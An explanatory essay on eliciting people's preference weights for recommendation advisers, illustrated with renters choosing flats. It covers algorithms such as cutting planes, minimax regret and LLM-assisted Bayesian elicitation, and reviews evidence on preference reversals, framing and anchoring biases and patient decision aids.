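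A further step is to record an interval for a weight instead of a single number. If Ruth's rent weight lies somewhere between, say, 0.7 and 0.85, the adviser recommends a flat only if it scores highest throughout that interval. Flat A does, since it beats flat B at any rent weight above two thirds. For a renter whose interval runs from 0.6 to 0.75, neither flat does, and the adviser should show both and explain what separates them. If the flat at 1,200 with a 40-minute commute is also available, it beats flat B at every rent weight above 0.57 and flat A at every weight below 1, so the adviser can recommend it to this renter without knowing the exact weight. Intervals can also represent Ruth's dilemma. If the flat near her father wins under some of the weights she might accept and the flat near the choir wins under others, a reduction of 10 will usually not decide between them. However, the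 ends of the interval are as precise as the single weight was, and someone who cannot say whether their weight is 0.7 or 0.75 may not be able to say where the range of acceptable weights stops.

Hard constraints represent what people refuse to trade. A wheelchair user who needs step-free access does not want a flat with stairs at any rent, and the model can remove such flats before it scores the rest. This respects part of Raz's point, because the adviser never asks the user to put a price on access. But if the model treats a loose remark as a hard constraint, it can remove options the person would accept. Suppose Daniel says in passing that he can't go above 1,400 a month. If the model treats this as a constraint, it removes flat B and leaves him with flat A, although he would pay up to 1,800 for the shorter journey.

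## How many questions are needed and how to choose them

An adviser that records an interval for a weight can narrow it by asking another question. With two attributes, ten questions shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original width if each answer halves it. More attributes need more questions, and how many more depends on the model's assumptions about the person's preferences.

### Counting the questions

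With d attributes there are d − 1 weights to find, since the last one follows from the rest. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* proves its lower bound on the number of questions by counting. The number of sets of weights that differ materially at accuracy ε is at least a constant times (1/ε)^(d−1). Each comparison has three possible replies (the first option, the second, or no preference), so Q comparisons can produce at most 3^Q sequences of replies. If 3^Q is smaller than the number of sets of weights, two people with materially different weights would give identical replies, and the adviser would be wrong about at least one of them. So Q has to grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). This requirement is mild, because doubling the number of attributes roughly doubles the minimum, and halving the error adds only about a fixed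 number of questions per attribute.

Finding the best option can take far more communication if the adviser drops the additive model and assumes only that preferences are *monotone*, meaning that improving one attribute never makes an option worse. The same paper shows that for two people with arbitrary monotone preferences, finding the option with the highest total utility takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with d in the worst case. The proof uses options that are good on exactly half of the attributes and bad on the others. Each person finds some of these acceptable and the rest worthless, without any pattern, and the task is to find one that suits both. There are 20 such options with 6 attributes and 184,756 with 20, and the communication needed grows in proportion to that number.

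The theorem does not apply directly to a single person, because a renter who already knew their favourite could name it. But if exactly one of the 184,756 options were acceptable, an adviser that could only ask for comparisons might still need 92,378 of them to find it.

The additive model saves questions by assuming that an answer about one pair of flats carries over to every other pair. The bounds show why that assumption would be useful, but they are not evidence that it holds. Other models make a weaker assumption. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) add up scores for small groups of attributes, so that Daniel's commute and the noise in his flat could share a score. Their house-buying example has 20 attributes and 47,775,744 possible houses but only 160 utilities to learn, because no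 group contains more than three attributes.

### Cutting away possible weights

Suppose the adviser knows nothing about Ruth, so her rent weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It asks whether she would pay 300 more a month for a commute 15 minutes shorter. She says no, so her weight is at least 0.5. It then asks whether she would pay 100 more for the same 15 minutes. She says no again, so her weight is at least 0.75. The adviser can now recommend flat A, which is best at any weight above two thirds, although Ruth's weight could still be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

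With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle, and each comparison draws a straight line across it. The answer shows which side of the line the person's weights are on. With more attributes the line becomes a plane, which gives *cutting-plane methods* their name. A cut through the middle of the remaining region rules out a large part of it whichever way the person answers. The version used in the heart transplantation research finds a central point far from all the boundaries. It then creates two options that someone with exactly those weights would find equally good and that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.

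A careless answer can rule out the person's true weights, and later questions will not restore them. The usual protection is to shift each cut slightly, so that the true weights are kept even if the person answers wrongly when two options are nearly equal. Each answer then rules out fewer weights, which slows the process down.

A cutting-plane method of this kind also has no guaranteed limit on how many questions it will take. The researchers therefore switch after 30 questions to a slower method, called sieving, that has a proven limit. In their simulations with six attributes, cutting planes alone took up to about 50 questions and sieving alone took over 100, while asking random questions had not finished after 250. The combination needed fewer questions than either method alone, and about as many as a binary search whose question count is close to the theoretical minimum. When answers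 were noisy, the combination's error was 30 per cent lower than the binary search's.

### Limiting the worst loss

Two questions were enough for Ruth because the adviser needed only a recommendation. *Minimax regret* is a rule for recommending an option while the weights are still uncertain. Boutilier and colleagues define an option's maximum regret as the most utility the person could lose by taking it instead of another option, under any weights they might have. The adviser recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

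For the renter whose rent weight lies between 0.6 and 0.75, flat A does worst at 0.6, where it scores 0.06 less than flat B. Flat B does worst at 0.75, where it scores 0.075 less than flat A. The rule therefore picks flat A, and the renter loses at most 0.06 points. In money, however, both worst cases are losses of 100 a month, so the flats tie. This is because a point is worth more money to someone who puts less weight on rent. Since the rule compares losses under different possible weights, its recommendation can depend on whether losses are measured in points or money, and money is easier for a renter to interpret.

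If the maximum regret is still too high, the adviser asks another question and recalculates. Boutilier and colleagues compare several ways to choose the question. In one, the adviser asks about the least certain number in the model, and the answer halves its range. For a model with n numbers and a total initial uncertainty of m, this brings the regret down to ε within n log(m/ε) questions. In another, the adviser asks only about numbers that affect the comparison between the current recommendation and the alternative that could beat it by the most. This method has a weaker theoretical guarantee but works much better in practice because it skips irrelevant questions, such as those about noise when every flat on the list is equally quiet.

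Judging each question by its least helpful answer is too cautious. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, found that the process can stall when every question has one answer that would not reduce the regret, even if the other answer would reduce it a lot. They avoid this by weighting the improvement from each answer by the probability of getting it. They consider only one question at a time. Questions can be more useful together than separately, but planning a sequence takes far more computation.

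Minimax regret is attractive mainly for its guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues mention procurement clients who wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be forgoing, which a good average result cannot provide. However, the method counts an improbable weight as much as a likely one. The guarantee also covers only the options the adviser has considered, so low regret on this week's flats does not ensure low regret on next week's. An adviser that will keep searching for Ruth therefore has a reason to learn her weight more precisely than today's choice requires.

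### Choosing questions by expected information

Bayesian methods give each possible weight a probability. They start from a prior, which describes what the adviser believes before asking anything, and after each answer they raise the probability of the weights that made that answer likely. They measure the remaining uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The *expected information gain* of a question q is the entropy of the weights θ before the question, minus their average entropy after the answer y:

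EIG(q) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y, q)]

If people answer without error, the expected information gained from a question equals the entropy of its answer, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer.

Suppose every rent weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A choice that flips at a weight of one half has two equally likely answers, so it yields 1 bit of information. The choice between flats A and B flips at two thirds, so the person has a one-third chance of preferring A, and the question yields 0.918 bits. By this measure, the adviser should start with the choice that flips at one half.

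But if A and B are the only flats available, that is the worse question. Half the time, the answer will show that the rent weight is above one half, which leaves the recommendation open. On average, the question removes only 0.459 of the 0.918 bits of uncertainty about which flat is better, while the choice that flips at a rent weight of two thirds removes all of it. *GUIDE* deals with this by measuring uncertainty about the ranking of the options instead of the weights. Someone who can say whether they prefer A or B hardly needs an adviser, so choosing questions carefully is more useful when the list is long or when easy comparisons can replace hard ones.

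Real answers also carry less information than these figures suggest. *GUIDE* sets the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for a lot of noise. With the flats' scores as utilities, this setting implies that someone with Ruth's weights would choose flat A 56 per cent of the time, and someone with Daniel's weights 43 per cent. One choice of flat A therefore multiplies the odds of Ruth's weights against Daniel's by only 1.3. The adviser will ask more questions than it needs to if people are more consistent than this, and will become confident too soon if they are less consistent.

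### What a language model adds

The methods described so far need a list of attributes before they can start, and they produce questions in the form of numbers. OPEN, the system introduced in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, uses a language model to list the attributes and put the questions into words, while a Bayesian program estimates the weights. In its test case, recommending news articles, the language model proposes ten attributes, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The Bayesian program starts with a wider range of possible weights for higher-ranked attributes, because people's preferences about those probably matter more.

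Each question compares two imaginary articles, each with two of the ten features. There are only 990 possible pairs of articles, so the program can calculate the expected information gain of every pair. The language model turns the pair with the highest gain into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each side. The program keeps a collection of candidate weights. When the person answers, it gives more influence to the candidates that predicted the answer and draws a new collection around them. To predict a choice between real articles, the language model marks which features each one has, and the program applies the weights.

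OPEN fixes its features before the first question. If the language model had left noise off Daniel's list, his answers could not have added it. Each feature is also either present or absent, which works better for the topics of news articles than for rent, where the amount matters.

*GUIDE* builds on OPEN and accepts several kinds of answer. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability that it updates after every answer. When the person chooses between two options, the candidates that rank the chosen option higher become more probable. When the person writes a sentence instead, a language model scores how strongly it bears on each attribute, and in which direction. The software converts those scores into a limited adjustment to the probabilities. If Daniel writes that he dreads a long journey home, candidates with a high commute weight become more probable, and his later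 choices between flats can strengthen or reverse that change. A sentence that mentions both affordability and a short journey should change the probabilities much less.

Putting text and choices on one scale is convenient, but the formula for choices is a standard model of how people choose, while the strength of a written statement depends on how a language model reads it. If the language model exaggerates that strength, the exaggeration affects the weights just as a real preference would.

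The system can also add an attribute during the conversation, but only if the attribute corresponds to measured features of the options and covers something the existing attributes miss. Daniel's need for quiet could enter the model only if the listings recorded street noise.

The software treats a remark about a limit as either a hard constraint or a soft rule, which makes conflicting weights less probable without ruling them out. If an option ranks highly but breaks a rule, the software can ask whether the rule is firm. That would stop the adviser from discarding flat B over Daniel's passing remark about 1,400 a month. *GUIDE* stops asking when the ranking has been stable for several turns and a few final comparisons, chosen to challenge the leading option, have not displaced it. So far its evaluation has used only simulated investors.

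### The cost of asking

Answering questions takes effort, and some people give up. In the heart transplantation study, participants who finished answered about 40 questions on average, and those who dropped out stopped after about eight. An adviser can save users effort by guessing some of their preferences from those of similar people.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, model this tradeoff. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Individuals depart from their group's taste on each preference with probability p. The system knows the size of the groups and the value of p, but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the others. The user's utility is

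U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses, so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, p is 0.1 and the groups are equally large. Without asking anything, the system gets half of the preferences wrong, and the average utility is 5. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average to 7.4. A second question adds little information and lowers the average to 6.6.

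If nine in ten users belong to the same group, the system can do well on average by treating everyone as a member of that group.

| Expected utility | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| User in the majority | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| User in the minority | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Average over all users | 8.2 | 7.0 |

The average is highest with no questions, so a system designed to maximise it will not ask any. It then gets nine out of ten preferences wrong for users in the minority. Two questions would make those users much better off, but the majority, which is nine times larger, would have to answer them too. The system harms people with unusual preferences even though it is right about the population, because its guesses are correct for most users and questions therefore seem like a waste of time.

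Park and colleagues find that a moderate concern for inequality, which gives more weight to badly served users, can increase the best number of questions, but that an extreme concern can reduce it again. If only the worst possible outcome matters, questions stop helping, because however many the system asks, there may still be a user for whom every remaining guess is wrong, leaving that user with zero utility.

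This last result depends on a question being as bad as an error. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and treating a question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number rose to nine with a strong concern for inequality, and to all ten with a still stronger one. The model assumes that every user finds a question equally tiresome, which is unlikely because some people have more time and patience than others.

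Priors based on other people have a similar effect in Bayesian systems, though a user's answers can overcome it. *GUIDE* first finds out which attributes a new user cares about, then uses survey data to start its estimate of their preferences near those typical of people like them. Suppose such a prior makes Ruth's weights nine times as probable as Daniel's. At *GUIDE*'s noise setting, Daniel would have to choose the nearer flat in nine comparisons like the one between A and B before his own weights became more probable than Ruth's.

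## Laboratory experiments on how elicited weights change with the question

The methods that choose questions efficiently treat wrong answers as random noise, so if Daniel sometimes slips, asking him more questions averages out his mistakes. Since around 1970, experimenters have also documented systematic errors, in which two questions that should reveal the same tradeoff produce different ones, and most people's answers shift in the same direction. Asking more questions in the same format would repeat such an error and make the adviser more confident in the distorted result.

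A common explanation is that people *construct* many preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than retrieving them from memory. The psychologist Tversky thought the main evidence for this view was that equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets of roughly equal expected value. One bet was safe, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other offered a bigger prize but a lower chance of winning it, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should also price it higher,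 but many people who chose it put a higher price on the other bet.

| Experiment | Pricing question | Priced the risky bet higher after choosing the safe one | Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the risky one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, bets played for money | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

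Careless answers would produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have one true preference and sometimes misreport it, and it fit none of the three experiments. The students in the first experiment rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals either.

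The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets with varied prizes and losses. The difference between the two possible losses predicted how many people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82) but had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes predicted how many people priced the risky bet higher (0.55) but not which bet they chose (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price, unlike those choosing between two bets, start from the prize, which is already in money, and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds.

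The students in the third experiment received long individual instructions and saw every question three times. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times. He priced the first bet at 400 points every time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could therefore sell him the second bet for 550, trade it for the first, which he prefers, and buy the first back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with no bet. The experimenter interviewed eleven students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how this cycle works, and two insisted that both answers were right.

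The economists Grether and Plott suspected a flaw in the method and ran their own experiments, which *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". In their first experiment, people who chose the safe bet priced the other bet higher 56 per cent of the time without financial incentives and 70 per cent of the time with them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even between bets that lose money on average.

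### The most important attribute counts for more in a choice

The format of a question also matters when the options involve no uncertainty, as when choosing a flat. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programmes. With the first, there would be 500 casualties a year, at a cost of $55 million. With the second, there would be 570, at a cost of $12 million. The first programme costs about $614,000 for each extra casualty it prevents. When people were asked to choose, 67 per cent took the first programme, which implied that they valued a prevented casualty at more than that amount. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the first programme.

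Most people consider safety the more important attribute, and it counts for more when they choose because it gives them an easy reason for choosing. Psychologists call this the *prominence effect*. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins also found it with other question formats. People favoured the option that was better on the main attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or gave equivalents in money. Rating scales fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the effect depends on the task's goal, with people giving the main attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal.

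This is a problem for the tradeoff method, in which people equate two options so that an adviser can help them choose one. Suppose a renter's matching answers imply a rent weight of 0.62, but the renter chooses between flats as if the weight were 0.72. The adviser may then recommend flat B when the renter would take flat A. The experiments cannot show which answer is the better guide, because people may rely too heavily on one easy reason when choosing and focus too much on the numbers when matching.

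Held-out accuracy does not settle this either, because it is measured against later choices. Weights learned from choices will favour the main attribute as much as the choices do, so they will predict further choices well whether or not the person would want that attribute to count so much on reflection.

Researchers also disagree about whether the format changes the weights, as Tversky and colleagues theorize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared attractiveness ratings with buying prices for bets in three experiments and found that the format changed the order of the bets in ways that this theory could not fit. They propose that the format affects how people combine the information. If so, correcting the weights would not be enough to convert one kind of answer into the other, because people might be adding the information in one format and multiplying it in the other.

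### Splitting an attribute and stretching its scale

An adviser that asks about "the commute" could instead ask about time on the train and time walking to the station. If these two attributes cover the same journey, their weights should add up to the commute's weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this with three objectives, which they split into three to six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight.

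Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in front of them and then adjust towards what they care about, but not far enough. Suppose Ruth adjusts only halfway. With two attributes, she starts at 0.5 for rent and stops at 0.65 instead of her true weight of 0.8. If the adviser splits the commute into two attributes, she starts at one third and stops at 0.57. The implied price of a minute is about 11 in the first case and 15 in the second, though her true price is 5. Both weights are below two thirds, so the adviser would recommend the wrong flat either way.

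Jacobi and Hobbs use their model to estimate the bias and correct for it, but a correction that works for a group may be wrong for one user. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that average weights across large groups do not describe individuals and tend towards equality. In a later experiment with Vrolijk, they found that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, and can change which attribute ranks first (*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, 2001). So if an adviser has a language model write the list of attributes, the model also influences the weights, in a direction that is hard to predict for any one person.

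A scale with a wider range requires a larger weight. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that people also adjusted their weights too little for this change, though in the right direction. The shortfall was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for direct ratios of importance. Letting people rely on whatever range they had in mind did not improve the weights.

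The advice can change if people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. The renter with a rent weight of 0.60 would pay about 13 a month for each minute saved. If the adviser shortens the rent scale to run from 1,000 to 1,500, the renter should lower that weight to 0.43 to keep the same trade-off. If the renter lowers it only half as far, to 0.51, the implied price drops to about 9 a minute. This is below the break-even price of 10, so the recommendation changes from flat B to flat A.

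### Arbitrary starting points

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed students a series of products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy the product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered up to about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. This irrelevant number influenced how much students would pay, but they still knew which products they liked more. Almost everyone offered more for the better of two wines than for the other, and more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball.

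The size of this effect is uncertain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure with similar goods and with lotteries and found that the arbitrary number had little influence. The original result is best read as showing that effects as large as a tripling can occur, but not every time.

The closest evidence for an adviser on flats comes from Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei's *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026). They asked 336 people in six European countries to make tradeoffs between monthly rent (600 to 1,500 euros), distance to work (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). About 85 per cent ranked rent first. Everyone answered two versions of the tradeoff questions. In one, someone who ranked rent first, work second and shops third said how far the rent would have to fall to be as good as cutting the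 distance to work from 15 to 5 kilometres. In the other, the same person said how much closer to work the flat would have to be to match cutting the distance to the shops from 500 to 100 metres.

Sun and colleagues predicted that people would start from the worst level of the attribute they were adjusting and stop too soon. In the first version, people who stop too soon treat the distance to work as worth only a small saving in rent, which lowers the weight of distance. In the second, they treat a small improvement in distance as enough to match the shops, which raises that weight. The averages moved as predicted.

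| Attribute, by each person's own ranking | Adjusting the most important attribute | Matching the least important attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Least important | 0.14 | 0.12 |

These shifts are small on average, but one person's weight for the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the versions. To see whether the differences mattered, Sun and colleagues generated sets of five flats, in which no flat was worse than another on every attribute, and ranked them under both sets of weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69, so the two rankings differed on the order of about one and a half of the ten possible pairs. Carelessness alone would cause some of that difference, so the correlation reflects the total inconsistency between the versions and not just the anchoring.

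Sun and colleagues propose asking in both directions and calculating the weights that best fit all the answers. For the top two attributes, the combined weights fell between the two extremes. They take this as evidence that the method reduces the bias, but a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them. With only three attributes, the third weight must also equal the one from the second version. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment cannot show that the combined weights are closer to them. It does show that an adviser who asks in only one direction will not notice the problem.

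### Health states and repeated questions

A standard gamble and a time tradeoff can give different scores for the same health state even when a person answers both without error. Suppose someone values a span of life in proportion to the square root of its length, so that each extra year adds less, and values time with bad knees at 90 per cent of the same time in good health. In the standard gamble they would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of death to be cured, so the state scores 0.9. In the time tradeoff they would give up as many as 1.9 of their next ten years, because 0.9 × √10 = √8.1, so the state scores 0.81.

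Biases further distort people's actual answers. Standard gambles commonly give higher values than time tradeoffs. In *A New Explanation for the Difference Between Time Trade-off Utilities and Standard Gamble Utilities*, Bleichrodt (2002) argues that this happens because people misjudge probabilities and treat death as a loss from their current position, both of which make them demand very good odds before accepting the gamble. In the time tradeoff, some biases raise the value and others lower it, so they partly cancel. He concludes that the time tradeoff is probably more accurate, although decision theorists have usually regarded the gamble as the standard.

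Answers also change over time. Torrance (1976), in *Social Preferences for Health States*, asked people to value the same health states twice, a year apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.53 for the standard gamble and 0.62 for the time tradeoff. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, but an adviser that stores a user's weights cannot assume they will still be right a year later.

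High reliability would not rule out bias either. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview chose the same bet all three times and priced the other bet higher all three times. He would have appeared consistent on a retest in either format.

### Does explaining one's reasons make choices worse?

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, raise the more general worry that analysing a preference can damage it. Students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had already ranked. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler think that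 people list the reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preference to fit the list.

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of personal fit, since a person may like a jam that experts don't. A follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured fit more directly. Students chose a poster to take home, and some weeks later, those who had explained their reasons before choosing were less happy with their poster than those who had not.

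Later work has narrowed the claim. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating unfamiliar quantities, which calls for deliberate calculation. Deciding whether a flat feels like home resembles the advertisement task, while weighing rent against distance resembles the estimation task. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested a related claim, that people choose better between complex options after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. They found no advantage for distraction among 399 people.

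If the original effect is real, it is a problem for free-form dialogue at least as much as for structured elicitation. A user asked to say what they liked about a flat has to list reasons, as the jam tasters had to, but a user can choose between two flats without giving any.

### Do preferences settle with experience?

Some economists accept these experiments but doubt that they reveal much about decisions people have practised. According to Plott's *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), people have consistent preferences and discover them through practice, feedback and real consequences. Their first answers to unfamiliar questions are impulsive, so it isn't surprising that those answers conflict.

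Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested this idea by comparing markets with individual decisions and by varying incentives, repetition and feedback. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals persisted under all the changes of method that Grether and Plott had tried, but that Grether and Cox reduced them. After several rounds in a market, people who still reversed did so about equally in both directions, as the theory of careless errors predicts.

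Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found that bidders in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the previous round's price. In that case the market is partly shaping their preferences, so bids that become more consistent don't show that bidders have discovered what they want.

Renters get little practice of either kind. Most people sign only a few leases, and learn what a long commute is like months after signing. An adviser can still give them some of this experience before asking for a weight. For example, Daniel could travel home from flat A's station at five o'clock on a weekday, which would teach him more about the extra 30 minutes than another ten tradeoff questions.

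### Procedures that limit the distortion

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept that people construct many of their preferences and ask what makes the construction sound. They compare the analyst to a builder who follows a building code. Even if there is no finished preference to check the answer against, an analyst can judge the process by asking whether the person considered all the attributes that matter to them, knew the ranges, and faced the tradeoffs instead of avoiding them by relying on one attribute.

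A *consistency check* elicits the same weight in two ways. One of Sun and colleagues' participants said that cutting the distance to work from 15 kilometres to 5 was worth a rent reduction of 500 euros, and that being 400 metres closer to the shops was worth 300. Combined with the participant's value curve for rent, those answers made distance to the shops 60 per cent as important as distance to work. In the other version, the same participant's answers made it 50 per cent as important. An adviser could show the person both figures and ask which looks right.

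The second question has to differ in format, or at least in its starting point, because two questions with the same bias will produce consistent answers. The students with high social security numbers would have passed any test of whether they offered more for better products. Agreement after a check also doesn't prove that the adviser has found the person's real preference. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, the experimenter became increasingly directive until most of the students changed an answer. They may have done so because they saw a mistake or, in some cases, just because they wanted the interview to end.

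*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how wrong a weight would have to be to change the recommendation. Ruth's rent weight of 0.8 would have to fall by 0.13, and Daniel's 0.5 would have to rise by 0.17. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the weight of the most important attribute shifted by 0.04 on average, too little to change either recommendation, but the largest shift was 0.53, enough to change both. In money terms, Ruth's recommendation would change if the adviser recorded more than double her price of 5 a minute, and Daniel's would change if it recorded less than half his price of 20. If someone's answers imply 11 a minute, a small error could change the recommendation, so the adviser should ask them again in another format or present the two flats as close.

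This makes the remedies less work than they first appear, because the adviser needs a second format only when a plausible distortion would change the advice. But sensitivity analysis varies only the weights that are in the model, so it cannot show that Daniel forgot to mention noise, or that the adviser split the commute into three attributes but kept rent as one.

### The same effects in conversation

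A chatbot can ask about preferences in ordinary language, without scales or missing numbers, but the wording of its questions may still affect the answers. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) moved six classic decision problems into a chat and gave them to 1,648 people. The language model GPT-4o mini first asked each person about their preferences on an unrelated subject, such as music, and then presented one of the problems in one of several wordings.

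Three of the problems tested *framing*, in which describing the same options differently changes people's choices. The other three tested *status quo bias*, in which people favour an option because it is described as the one they already have. Pilli and Nallur also varied the opening conversation. Half of the participants answered simple questions such as "Do you like listening to pop music?" The rest compared performers. The chatbot gave each performer's fee, rating and number of shows relative to other performers', and participants had to remember the details of the last performer.

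The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. The difference between 45 and 55 per cent gives an h of 0.2, and the difference between about 32 and 68 per cent gives 0.73.

| Problem | After simple questions | After complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: two plans, one of them risky | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Framing: public transport or car, with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 0.57 |
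| Framing: a restaurant's distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Status quo: dividing a budget | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Status quo: choosing between college jobs | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Status quo: choosing an investment | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Status quo bias was clear in two of the three problems, whichever questions came first. Two of the framing effects were statistically significant after the complex questions, but none were after the simple ones. Participants also reported much higher mental demand after the complex questions. The extra effort seems to have made people more easily influenced by the wording of a later, unrelated choice.

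This finding is as much a problem for badly designed structured elicitation as for conversation. The complex questions were also meant to elicit preferences, and they required the kind of arithmetic and memory that a long series of tradeoff questions can require. An adviser that takes a user through forty difficult comparisons and then asks for a decision may be asking at the worst time. It would be better to keep the comparisons short and let the user return to the final choice later.

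Pilli and Nallur did not measure weights, and their participants chose from fixed options instead of describing what they wanted. Their results therefore can't show whether free-form dialogue distorts tradeoffs more or less than a questionnaire does. They do show that a question's wording can influence people's choices even in a chat window.

The other effects have obvious counterparts in open conversation, though these experiments did not test them there. The first rent mentioned can act as an anchor. A chatbot that asks three questions about the journey and one about the rent has, in effect, split the commute into several attributes. "Which would you rather have?" is a choice question and "How much more would you pay?" is a matching question, even if they come up naturally. A questionnaire at least fixes these features in advance, so its designer can reverse the order for half of the users,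 or ask the same user in both directions, and measure the difference. In a free conversation, these features change with every user, and without recorded weights there is no earlier result to compare with if the user answers differently the following week.

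## Randomised trials of patient decision aids

Laboratory experiments show that the weight people give each consideration depends on the question they are asked, but they don't show whether asking people about their tradeoffs helps them choose better. Medical researchers have tested this in randomised trials of patient decision aids since at least the 1980s.

For someone with a painful knee, an aid might compare a joint replacement with pills and physiotherapy and give the evidence on the benefits and harms of each. To help patients work out what matters to them, some aids only describe the outcomes well enough for the patient to imagine living with them. Others include a *values clarification method*, an exercise such as listing pros and cons, rating the outcomes or choosing between imaginary treatments. Some of these exercises then calculate which treatment best fits the patient's answers,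 as an adviser with an additive model would.

### Decision aids against usual care

The largest review is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, most often about heart treatment, cancer screening and cancer treatment. Comparison groups received usual care, which could mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on another topic or nothing at all. The reviewers rated how certain they were of each result.

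| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
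| Informed choice that matches one's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

The aids added no time to consultations when patients used them beforehand, and only 1.5 minutes when patients used them with the clinician.

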